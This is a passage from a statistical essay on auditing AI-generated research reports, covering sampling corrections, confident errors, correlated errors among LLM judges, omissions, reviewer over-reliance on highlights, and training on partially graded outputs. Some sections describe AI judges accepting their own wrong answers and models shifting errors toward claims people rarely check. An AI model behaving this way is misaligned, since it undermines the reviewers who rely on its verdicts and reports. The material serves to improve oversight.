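Suppose the score flags the 100 high-risk claims and the reviewer checks only those, finding 30 errors. The score's *recall*, the share of all errors that it flags, appears to be 100% because every error the reviewer found was flagged. Its true recall is 30 of 72, or 42%. The false alarm rate, the share of correct claims that the score flags, also appears to be 100%, because all 70 correct claims the reviewer checked were flagged. The true rate is 70 of 928, or 7.5%.

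Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. Doctors usually send patients with a positive screening test for a biopsy or another definitive test, but rarely do so after a negative result. A study of only the patients with definitive results will therefore overestimate the share of ill people the screening test detects.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. It requires definitive results for at least some patients who screened negative. For a risk score, let $N_F$ and $N_U$ be the numbers of flagged and unflagged claims, and let $\hat p_F$ and $\hat p_U$ be the error rates in a random sample of each. The corrected recall is

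$$\frac{N_F\,\hat p_F}{N_F\,\hat p_F + N_U\,\hat p_U}.$$

Suppose the reviewer checks 50 of the 100 flagged claims and finds 15 errors, then checks 50 of the 900 unflagged claims and finds 2. The raw recall is 15 of 17, or 88%. The corrected recall is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.30}{100 \times 0.30 + 900 \times 0.04} = \frac{30}{66} \approx 45\%.$$

This is the Horvitz–Thompson correction applied to a ratio, with each flagged error counting as 2 errors and each unflagged error as 18.

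The correction removes nearly all the bias, but the result depends heavily on a few verdicts. If the reviewer found one unflagged error instead of two, the estimated recall would be 63%. In about 9% of draws, the reviewer would find no unflagged errors and the estimate would be 100% again. A reviewer who picks unflagged claims that look odd, instead of drawing them at random, will probably find more errors than a random sample would and underestimate the recall.

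### Sampling the claims rated as safe

Lawyers call a random sample of unflagged items an *elusion sample*. In a large lawsuit, they may use software to rank documents by likely relevance, read the ones near the top and set the rest aside. They then sample the documents they set aside to estimate the *elusion rate*, which is the share of those documents that is relevant.

Under Neyman allocation, the 38 checks in the low-risk group serve as an elusion sample. Even if all 38 claims are correct, the rest of the group may still contain errors. If a share $p$ of the group is wrong, the chance that all 38 are correct is about $(1-p)^{38}$. This chance stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 7.6%, so the 95% upper limit on errors in the group is about 45. The reviewer therefore can't even conclude that the low-risk group contains fewer errors than the high-risk group, which has 30.

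If $n$ checks find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly $3/n$. Allowing for the group's finite size, the reviewer would need about 235 checks without an error to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 6 of the 600 claims are wrong, which is more than twice the budget for the whole report. A team that produces 30 similar reports could pool their elusion samples instead. If 2% of low-risk claims are wrong, the 1,140 pooled checks would find about 23 errors and estimate the rate with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points.

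Recall can also be poor when the elusion rate is low. Only 42 of the 900 unflagged claims are wrong, an elusion rate of 4.7%, but those 42 are 58% of all the errors in the report. Someone who quotes an elusion rate should therefore also give the estimated number of missed errors.

### Confident errors

Even a perfectly calibrated risk score can rate some errors as safe. If it gives 600 claims a 2% risk, about 12 of them will be wrong. The score will miss more errors if it relies on the model's confidence and the model assigns high confidence to false claims.

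Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for errors that a model made with high certainty on factual questions it had repeatedly answered correctly. They put each question in a new setting, such as a message from a child who needs help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers. They measured certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy and the probability of the first token, and chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still on the "certain" side of the threshold.

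On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B's confident errors recurred across two settings more often than chance would explain, overlapping by 27%, compared with under 4% for random selections from its errors. Training a model to follow instructions also made its certainty less informative. About 20% of the original Mistral model's errors had a probability above 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability above 0.9.

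A follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), *HACK*, tested whether the models had the knowledge. The researchers adjusted a model's activations to push it towards correct answers, which should work only if the model has the right answer stored. This reduced errors by up to 22% on questions whose answers the model seemed to know and by less than 8% on the others. The models made confident errors despite having the knowledge in 9% to 43% of cases. Some methods for preventing errors worked well on average but failed disproportionately on these confident errors.

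Both studies used prompts chosen to provoke mistakes and tested models with at most 27 billion parameters. They show that confident errors exist and recur, but not how common they are in a research report.

Asking the model again does not expose an error that it repeats every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model had got wrong and separated the errors that never changed from those that did. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the changing errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the constant ones. Below 0.5, the score tends to rate errors as safer than correct answers. Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer changing errors than smaller ones, but about as many constant errors. Constant errors may therefore make up a growing share of mistakes as models improve.

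Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, expect a similar shift because models increasingly admit when they don't know something. These admissions replace doubtful errors, so most of the remaining errors are confident ones. The researchers re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models and found that the detection methods flagged expressions of doubt more often than confident errors. With a risk score of this kind, a reviewer of the report on hospital infections might check a sentence that already warns of weak evidence and miss a false one stated confidently.

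Evidence on whether newer models are better calibrated is mixed. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.169 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.096 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.053 for a human tester. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measured confidence as the agreement among ten answers to each of 48 hard science questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from a cheaper tier, was wrong on 20% of the questions where it reached that level of agreement. These rates are rough because there were so few questions, but they suggest that the most capable model may not give the most useful signal.

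Confidence is also hard to compare across models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several models a quiz on reading charts. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol stated almost the same average confidence, 97.8 and 97.9 out of 100, but Gemini was right 84% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 97%. The type of measure matters as well. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 measures of uncertainty and found that their link with hallucination varied widely between tasks and was often weak, although the three models used were old and small.

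Reweighting keeps the estimate unbiased despite confident errors, but can't make the estimate precise. The 12 low-risk errors are a sixth of all the errors in the report, but they contribute 39% of the estimate's variance under the square-root rule.

### Kinds of error that nobody thought to score

Suppose the model that wrote the report mislabels infections per 1,000 patient-days as infections per 100 patients. The citations are real, the numbers match the sources and the model's confidence is high. A risk score based on invented references, mismatched numbers and low confidence will rate every claim with this error as safe.

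Detectors trained on one kind of text can fail in this way on another. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested detectors that mark the unsupported words in a text. It scored them by F1, which is high only if a detector marks most of the unsupported words and little else. LettuceDetect scored 0.83 on answers based on a supplied passage, a task it had trained on, but 0.20 on biographies. GPT-5 mini, prompted without special training, scored between 0.40 and 0.60 on all six tasks. A general model may therefore be a safer source of risk scores when the reviewer doesn't know what errors to expect.

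A random sample can include an unexpected kind of error, but it often misses rare ones. If 5 of the 12 errors rated low-risk involve the confused units, a reviewer following the square-root rule has a 27% chance of selecting any of them.

Actively searching for these errors can work better. In *Beat the Machine* (2015), Josh Attenberg, Panos Ipeirotis and Foster Provost paid people to find web pages that a classifier would get wrong, such as offensive pages that it rated as harmless. They paid more when the classifier was more confident in its mistake, which encouraged people to look for unknown unknowns instead of borderline cases.

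Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) automated part of the search in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. Their method takes the items on which a model is confident and groups those with similar features. A person checks a few items from different groups, and the software then directs more checks to the groups where errors have turned up, while still trying the others occasionally. The method works if unknown unknowns cluster, as unit mix-ups would in claims about infection rates, but it helps little with isolated errors.

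You can't estimate how many errors remain from either kind of search. If a determined colleague finds 5 errors among the low-risk claims, the group contains at least 5, but the total could be 6 or 60. The number found depends on the colleague's skill and persistence, and no claim has a known probability of being checked.

A reviewer can still get a valid estimate by doing the search before drawing the random sample. If the colleague examines 40 claims and finds 5 errors, the estimated total number of errors is 5 plus the weighted estimate for the other 960 claims. Because the search revealed the problem with units, the reviewer can also put the remaining claims with infection rates in a separate stratum before the draw.

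### Errors that the autorater shares

An autorater can catch errors that a risk score misses, but only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the report. The danger of shared mistakes is greatest when one model does both jobs. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images, then asked each model in a fresh conversation whether its answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers.

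Because some models might just be lenient, the researchers had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six without revealing which model wrote them. After adjusting for lenient judges and for errors that were easy to accept, a model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't fix this, because the model repeated the original error or gave an answer compatible with it in 79% of cases.

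The researchers also tried a narrower question, asking the model to report one visual detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, without showing it either answer. This caught 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also rejected 12% of the right ones. For the report on hospital infections, a similar check might involve asking an autorater what rate a source gives for a particular hospital, without showing it the report's figure.

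Using models from different companies may not make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For $n$ judges with an average error correlation of $\rho$, the equivalent number of independent judges is

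$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

which is about 1.4 for these three. The average correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. But a panel that mixed the two kinds was right slightly less often than the three leading models alone (91.5% against 93.3%), because the small models made many more errors of their own.

Models can make the same mistakes, so unanimous agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right than it would be if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included many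 questions on which people disagreed, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings.

The same doubt applies when the judges are of different types. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, the model in PremiseCheck that returns only a probability. Shared training could explain this, but so could unstated conventions in the human grading.

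Other studies found much less overlap. In Tan and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a constant error. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Low overlap doesn't prove that errors are independent, however. If two independent judges were each wrong 10% of the time, both would be wrong on only about 5% of the items that at least one got wrong.

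A second autorater helps less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. In the earlier example, the autorater missed 36 of the 72 errors. If a second one also caught half of the 72, the two would together leave 18 undetected if their misses were independent, but about 28 if their misses had a correlation of 0.56. A reviewer who checked only the claims on which the autoraters disagreed would miss all 28. Random human checks could still select them, which keeps the difference estimator unbiased.

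### Omissions

The report on hospital infections might leave out an outbreak that its own sources describe. A reviewer could check all 1,000 claims without discovering the omission. An omission isn't in the sampling frame and has no inclusion probability, so reweighting can't correct for it.

Omissions are harder for AI reviewers to detect than other errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing text or deleting information. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that some might be unreported.

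Pooling reviewers this way also creates work. The eleven systems made about 3,600 comments on the ten papers, including duplicates, and Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI judges were worse at detecting omissions than added or altered content in clinical notes, which AI systems now draft from recorded consultations. The researchers made pairs of notes that differed by one error. In 293 pairs the flawed note lacked a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it contained an added or altered fact. Eight versions of an AI judge scored the notes against the transcript. Counting ties as half, they gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of the pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% of the pairs with omissions, where guessing would give 50%. Changing the judge's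 instructions, asking it eight times or using a different company's model did not remove the gap.

It is unclear whether people have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues did not test reviewers on this, but they cite a study in which physicians read AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and did about as well on omissions as on factual mistakes. But *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that missing premises in a chain of reasoning were harder to spot than contradictions or inventions, for both people and models. The results may differ because physicians know from experience what a message to a patient should contain, while readers of an unfamiliar argument don't know what to look for.

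A reviewer who deletes a wrong claim from a report without looking for the right one can leave the report less complete. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied answer keys that list every acceptable answer to a question. In one test, AI reviewers caught planted extra entries six to seven times as often as planted omissions. Even after subtracting false alarms on correct keys, they caught 30% of the extra entries and 9% of the omissions. Reviewers who delete wrong entries but overlook missing ones will shorten the key without completing it.

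The remedy that worked for Fox and colleagues made omissions checkable by having a model list the facts in the transcript, then check whether each one appeared in the note. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. Another, which did everything in a single model call, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both usually missed the omission when another part of the note still mentioned the missing fact, such as a diagnosis that referred to an examination result the note no longer recorded.

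Such a list gives the reviewer a second sampling frame. Suppose a model finds 400 important facts in the sources for the report on hospital infections, and the reviewer looks for a random 50 of them in the report. If 5 are missing, an estimated 10% of the important facts, or about 40, are missing from the report, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Checking these 50 facts would take half the checking budget, and the result would be separate from the error rate of the claims.

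The list can only contain facts from the sources the model read. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, points out that a lawyer who wants to know whether an AI-drafted filing overlooks an important precedent has to redo the research. Williams contrasts this with ranking documents for a lawsuit, where the collection is fixed and reviewers can draw an elusion sample from everything the software rejected. Williams also argues that statistical methods don't apply to a generated document at all. That is too strong, because a reviewer can list and sample the claims in the document, but it is a fair objection to any estimate of what the research failed to find.

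Auditors of the US food-assistance programme SNAP deal with this problem by looking for information outside the case file. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates an AI system that flags possible mistakes before the state pays a household. The simulation assumes that the system can catch mistyped wages, because the payslip is in the file, but not income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. The official error rate can include undisclosed income because state auditors draw a random sample of households, interview them again and collect new information. A reviewer of the report on hospital infections could similarly choose a few countries at random, search for evidence on each from scratch, and compare the results with the report.

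## How marking segments as risky changes what reviewers notice

A reviewing interface can show people the risk score, for example by highlighting the 100 high-risk claims in the report on hospital infections. Of the report's 72 errors, 30 would be highlighted and 42 would be in unmarked text, which a reviewer who trusts the highlights may read less carefully. Most of the evidence on this comes from research on medical imaging, where software marks suspicious areas on scans for a person to inspect.

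### Cues in visual search

Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, asked 163 people to say whether displays of twelve letters contained a T or only Ls. A noisy background imitated breast tissue, and a third of the displays contained a T.

One group saw only the letters. The other two groups also saw a red circle around one letter in every display that had a T and in half of the displays that didn't. When there was a T, the circle was around it 75% of the time for one group and 25% of the time for the other. The researchers didn't tell people how reliable the circles were. The table gives times for displays without a T and, for the two groups that saw circles, includes only those with a circle.

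| Group | T found when circled | T found when the circle was elsewhere | T found overall | Time to answer "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No circles | – | – | 63% | 4.4 seconds |
| Circles right 75% of the time | 89% | 42% | 78% | 3.3 seconds |
| Circles right 25% of the time | 84% | 62% | 67% | 4.5 seconds |

The reliable circles helped overall. Weighting the two detection rates gives

$$0.75 \times 89\% + 0.25 \times 42\% \approx 77\%,$$

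compared with 63% without circles. (The 78% in the table is the researchers' own figure.) But people found a third fewer of the targets that the circles missed. A trial that reported only the overall rate would show a gain of 14 points and no sign of this loss.

Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on what share of the targets the cues mark. If these detection rates held and the cues marked a share $r$ of the targets, people would find $0.89r + 0.42(1-r)$ of them. This exceeds the 63% found without cues only if $r$ is above about 45%. In the report on hospital infections, the high-risk group contains only 42% of the errors, so a reviewer who read the whole report would find about 44 errors with highlights and 45 without. With highlights, about 24 of the 28 missed errors would be in unmarked claims. Without them, the reviewer would miss 27 errors, about 16 of them in those same claims.

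This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because people adjust to how accurate the cues are. The circles that were right only 25% of the time caused no measurable loss. People still looked at the circled letter early, but when it turned out to be an L, they went on to search the rest of the display.

The search times suggest that the reliable circles did harm by making people search less. People in that group gave up sooner on displays without a T, which psychologists call *early quitting*, and slightly sooner still when a circle appeared (3.3 seconds, against 3.5 without one).

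Quitting early was partly sensible. The proportions in the experiment imply that when a circle surrounded an L, there was a T elsewhere only 20% of the time if the circles were reliable, compared with 43% if they were unreliable. People with reliable cues were therefore less likely to find a T if they kept searching. A reviewer of a report might stop early for the same reason, but this is sensible only if missing an error does little harm.

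Moher and colleagues also describe an earlier eye-tracking study by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012). People in that study looked at less of the display when it contained computer-generated marks, and missed more targets when a mark was in the wrong place. However, their response times didn't show the same early quitting.

Experiments with mammograms show a similar reliance on cues. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, trained university volunteers to find cancers that she had added to real mammograms. Of every 100 images with a cancer, 60 had a red box around it, 20 had a box somewhere else and 20 had no box. People missed the fewest cancers when the box was in the right place and the most when there was no box, the condition closest to an unflagged error in a report.

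That comparison doesn't show whether the boxes made people worse at finding unmarked cancers than they would have been without them. An earlier experiment by Kunar's group did include people who never saw boxes. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) reports that those people missed fewer cancers than people whose software had failed to mark the cancer. In the 2023 paper's own first experiment, the boxes affected judgement as well as search. When the box was in the wrong place, people were more likely to find a cancer but call it benign.

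### Highlights in text

The best evidence on text comes from translation. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. A quarter saw no highlights. The others saw highlights based on a trained error detector, the translation model's own uncertainty, or the edits that three other translators had made to the same text.

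The researchers planted 13 serious errors, such as swapped numbers or a deleted "not". Translators without highlights corrected 44% of them, and translators with highlights corrected 60% to 63%, depending on the type of highlight. Most of the planted errors were highlighted, so this is mainly evidence that highlighting helps people fix the errors it marks.

The detector left three of the planted errors unmarked in both languages. Translators who saw its highlights corrected 36% of these, compared with 39% for translators who saw none. One of the three errors was text that was not in the original. All six translators without highlights corrected it, but only half of those with highlights did. With six people and three errors in each condition, the sample is too small to show whether highlights make translators worse at detecting unmarked errors.

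Edits outside the highlights give a broader but less direct measure. The highlights covered 12% to 20% of the text, and between 47% and 79% of the text that translators edited was unmarked. Sarti and colleagues also found that Dutch translators with highlights edited the unmarked passages less than those without highlights edited the same passages. This held for all three types of highlight and both kinds of document. On social media posts, for example, translators who saw highlights based on other translators' edits changed 7% of the unmarked text, compared with 15% for those who saw no highlights.

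The Italian translators, by contrast, edited unmarked passages more when they had highlights. Each condition had only three translators per language, and translators vary a lot in how much they edit, so individual habits could explain both results. Many edits also change style rather than correct errors.

*The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) tested highlights on AI-written answers about fictional company documents. Twelve people used the answers to complete short quizzes, and could open the documents to check. They got 78% of questions right without highlights and 84% with suspicious sentences highlighted in one colour. They got 88% right when statements that contradicted the documents and statements that the documents didn't support had separate colours, and 87% when an explanation of each highlight was added.

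People ranked the version with explanations as the most useful, although it didn't improve their accuracy further. They also opened the documents less often with explanations than with two colours alone, about 9 times per 20 answers instead of 12. The evidence for that difference is weak, but some participants did say that the explanations let them answer without checking.

The detector in this experiment had flagged every planted error, so the main results contain no unmarked errors. In a final round, Kamei and colleagues reversed the detector's labels on half of the answers. People got 79% of questions right on those answers and 90% on the rest. This round came last and used different questions for the two halves, so fatigue or harder questions could account for some of the gap. The result also doesn't separate the effect of leaving an error unmarked from the effect of flagging a correct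 sentence.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, had 120 people use an AI search tool to choose between pairs of cars. They set up one comparison so that the tool, built on the now very old GPT-3, would often get a measurement wrong and assign the wrong number a low probability. In that comparison, 26% of people chose the right car when the answer was plain text. This rose to 53% when low-probability numbers were coloured red, and to 58% when the others were coloured green too. Most of the people who saw colours searched again before deciding.

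This is a large improvement, but the set-up made the wrong number likely to be red. The result doesn't show what people do when a wrong number is green, as a confident error would be.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Requiring some people to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion led them to accept more wrong ones. People who were sceptical of AI caught more mistakes, while a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Every figure came with a suggestion, so the study can't compare marked items with unmarked ones.

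Of these four studies, only the one by Sarti and colleagues gives separate results for errors that the highlights missed, and only three of those errors were unmarked in both languages.

### Whether the imaging results apply to documents

One reason to doubt that these findings apply is that a red circle may grab more attention than a label beside a paragraph. Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested this in *The message matters* by replacing the box on the mammogram with a message next to it, such as "Cancer Present". The message was right for two thirds of the images. Across four experiments with 152 people, participants still missed more cancers when the message failed to report them, although one of the four showed the reverse. So the effect doesn't seem to need a bright mark on the image.

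The effect was larger when every image carried a verdict, including "Cancer Absent", than when only suspicious images had a message. People missed the fewest cancers when suspicious images carried a definite warning and the others had no message. This result is a reason to leave low-risk claims in a report unmarked rather than label them "verified" or colour them green. But Patterson and Kunar had no group without messages, so they could not measure how much harm the messages did compared with unaided reading.

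Early quitting also appears to depend on what people learn about the cues, since only the reliable circles caused it. That learning isn't specific to images, so someone who finds that a report's highlights are usually right has the same reason to spend less time on everything else.

However, the effect is likely to be smaller in documents. Most participants in the imaging experiments were untrained, answered within seconds and chose when to stop looking, whereas professional translators have to go through the whole text. Some of those who noticed that the highlights missed errors told Sarti and colleagues that they had stopped relying on them and checked every sentence, much like the people with unreliable circles. But training may not protect reviewers enough, because Patterson and Kunar cite evidence that radiologists also rely too much on computer marks.

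The way the reviewer works probably matters more than whether the material is an image or a text. A reviewer who skims all 1,000 claims for anything that looks wrong is doing a visual search and can easily miss an unmarked error, whereas one who has to give a verdict on each of 100 listed claims can't skip any. Flags could still affect how thoroughly the second reviewer checks. The reviewer might accept the first passage that seems to support a claim marked as safe, but keep reading until something looks wrong when a claim is marked as risky.

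### What a flag does to the estimate

Reweighting corrects for how the software chose the claims, but not for mistakes in the verdicts. If flags change verdicts, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate will equal, on average, the number of claims that reviewers would reject when they can see the flags. This can differ from the number of errors, and checking more claims won't remove the difference.

Suppose reviewers of the report on hospital infections would judge every claim correctly if they couldn't see the risk score. When the interface highlights the high-risk claims, they catch all 30 errors there but miss a third of the 42 errors in the other claims, the same relative loss as in Moher and colleagues' experiment. The estimate then averages 58 errors instead of 72, or 5.8% instead of 7.2%, and checking all 1,000 claims with the same highlighting would give the same underestimate.

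Flags can also make reviewers too harsh. If they wrongly rejected 10% of the 70 correct high-risk claims, the estimate would rise to 65 errors, or 6.5%. This is closer to the truth, but only because the false rejections partly offset the missed errors. The estimate would be 37 errors instead of 30 in the high-risk group, and 28 instead of 42 in the rest of the report. Someone who used these verdicts to evaluate the risk score would conclude that it flags 57% of errors, when it actually flags 42%.

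This problem is worse for the difference estimator if reviewers can see the autorater's verdicts. In the earlier example, human checks raised the autorater's total from 50 errors to an average of 72. If reviewers accepted half of the autorater's mistakes, the checks would make only half of that correction, and the estimate would average 61.

The estimate would also look more precise. Reviewers would disagree with the autorater 25 times instead of 50, which would cut the standard error from 2.12 percentage points to 1.5 if each claim had a 10% chance of being checked. If a reviewer always agreed with the autorater, the estimate would be 5.0% with a standard error of zero.

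### Showing the flags after the first verdict

The most direct remedy is to have people judge the material before they see the flags. In her second experiment, Kunar compared showing boxes from the start with showing them only after people had answered, then letting them change their answers. Showing the boxes afterward reduced the share of cancers missed from 29% to 21%, with no clear increase in false alarms.

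The improvement came from images where the box was in the wrong place. When the software had not marked the cancer at all, the order made no clear difference. When the box was right, people missed more cancers if they saw the box second (11% compared with 6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to change their first answer.

Some of the improvement may not be real. Participants reported only whether a cancer was present, not where it was. Someone who missed the cancer, then saw a box around healthy tissue and changed their answer to "present", would count as having found it. Kunar acknowledges this ambiguity, and participants spent only about half a second on the second look, which is too short for much searching. But if people had just been following the boxes, false alarms on healthy images with a box should also have risen, and they did not. A document interface can avoid the problem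 by asking reviewers to say which claim is wrong and why.

Another objection is that people may read less carefully if they know that software will catch what they miss. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of the image on the first pass when they expected computer marks later. She replies that people made fewer errors overall when the marks came second than when they were shown from the start. But her comparison didn't include unaided reading, so the first pass could still have been less thorough.

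For the report on hospital infections, the reviewer could record a first verdict on each selected claim, then see the flag and revise the verdict if necessary. The first verdicts would be used to estimate the error rate, and the revised ones to correct the report. Because the reviewer gives the first verdict before seeing the flag, the flag can't bias that verdict towards the risk score, although a reviewer who expects a flag might put less effort into the first check.

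The second step should be compulsory if the aim is to catch errors. When Kunar let people choose whether to see the boxes after answering, they viewed them for only 34% of images. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes were always visible, but raised fewer false alarms.

### Warnings, hidden selection and planted errors

Telling reviewers that the flags are fallible takes less effort, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Kunar and Watson told one group of participants that the boxes help people find cancers, and another that wrong boxes can make people miss them. The two groups performed equally well. In a second experiment, the warning said that the boxes were often wrong and ordered people to ignore them. People who read it missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms, and they still benefited from correct boxes.

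Half of the images in that experiment contained a cancer. When the researchers repeated it with cancers in 10% of the images, the strong warning reduced only false alarms. Error rates in AI reports are usually closer to 10% than to 50%. In the report on hospital infections, 7.2% of claims were wrong. It would also be odd to produce a risk score, show it to reviewers and then tell them to ignore it.

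Software can use risk scores to select claims for review, then shuffle them and present them all in the same way, without marking which ones scored as high-risk. Reviewers then have no flag to react to. None of the experiments described here tested this method, so the argument for it depends on how the bias arises. Reviewers may still guess that some claims are high-risk, such as a very precise statistic with no source.

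Shuffling also helps because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In one laboratory study that Kunar describes, people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. If a reviewer checked the high-risk claims in one batch and the low-risk claims in another, errors would be fifteen times as common in the first. The reviewer might then become less alert during the second, where each missed error has the largest weight. Under the Neyman plan, a shuffled list of 100 claims would contain about 11 errors, spread evenly throughout.

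Beck and colleagues' results suggest that if reviewers have to find the right answer whenever they reject a claim, they will accept some wrong claims because that is less work. The interface could also ask for all the verdicts first and leave the corrections until later, or assign them to someone else.

A team can test whether any of these measures work by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, as Sarti and colleagues did. Some errors should be in flagged claims and some in unflagged ones, since a single overall rate could hide the loss. With 20 errors in each group, a difference as large as 89% versus 42% would be obvious. To confirm a difference between 70% and 60%, the team would need about 180 in each group, which is feasible only over many reports.

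The catch rates can also correct the estimate. If reviewers catch two thirds of the planted errors in unflagged claims, the 28 errors they would report there imply about 42 real ones. A catch rate based on 20 planted errors is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, which would add about 0.7 points of uncertainty to the report's error rate.

This correction assumes that planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones. Sarti and colleagues' planted errors varied widely in this respect. Without highlights, all six translators corrected the extra text, but all six left the same three of the four wrong acronyms uncorrected. Planting many errors may also keep reviewers more alert than they would be on an ordinary report, because errors become less rare. The team should therefore plant only a few in each report, copy the kinds of error found in earlier full checks, and keep a list so that it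 can remove them all before publication.

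## What a model learns when only its risky segments are graded

Developers can also use human verdicts to train the model that wrote the report or the one that assigns the risk scores. If reviewers check mostly risky claims, the training data will be an unrepresentative sample of the model's work. Reweighting corrects for this when the goal is to estimate an error rate, but it is less dependable in training, where the model's errors can also shift towards claims that people rarely check.

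### From verdicts to training signal

The verdicts can be used to train a *step grader*, or process reward model, which predicts whether each step of an answer is right. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label the steps in AI-written solutions to hard mathematics problems. The grader was trained to predict these labels, and each solution was scored by multiplying the grader's probabilities that each step was right. A step grader can pick the best of several answers or supply rewards for training another model. For the report on hospital infections, the grader's predictions could serve as risk scores.

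Verdicts can also act directly as penalties in *reinforcement learning*, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt. The software then calculates an *advantage* for each answer $g$ from its reward $r_g$:

$$A_g = \frac{r_g - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Every word in an answer shares the same advantage, so a penalty for one wrong claim also counts against the correct claims around it.

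In both cases, the team must decide how to treat the segments that nobody checked. Suppose a reviewer selects claims in the report on hospital infections by the square-root rule and finds about 12 of the 72 errors. The table shows the share of claims in the resulting training data that would be labeled "wrong". In the last row, an autorater catches half of the errors in each group and wrongly flags 1.5% of correct claims.

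| Treatment of unchecked claims | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (True error rate) | 30% | 10% | 2% | 7.2% |
| Drop them | 30% | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| Count them as correct | 7.0% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Use the autorater's verdict | 19% | 6.9% | 2.5% | 5.5% |

Dropping the unchecked claims gives the right error rate within each group, although the labels include too many high-risk claims overall.

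Counting unchecked claims as correct is much worse, because it labels about 60 errors as right. It also makes high-risk claims appear 58 times as likely to be wrong as low-risk ones, instead of 15 times. If the team retrained its risk score on these labels, the square-root rule would cut the chance of checking a low-risk claim from 6.0% to 4.2% in the next report. Direct penalties have the same flaw by default. If a report loses reward only for the errors that reviewers find, an undiscovered error is treated the same as a correct claim.

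Using automatic verdicts for the segments people didn't grade can make training fail. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, using the most common of each model's own answers as the label. If five of eight answers give the same wrong number and two give the right one, training rewards the five. The models improved at first and then got rapidly worse. Label accuracy had been falling before the collapse, as each round of training reinforced the models' mistakes.

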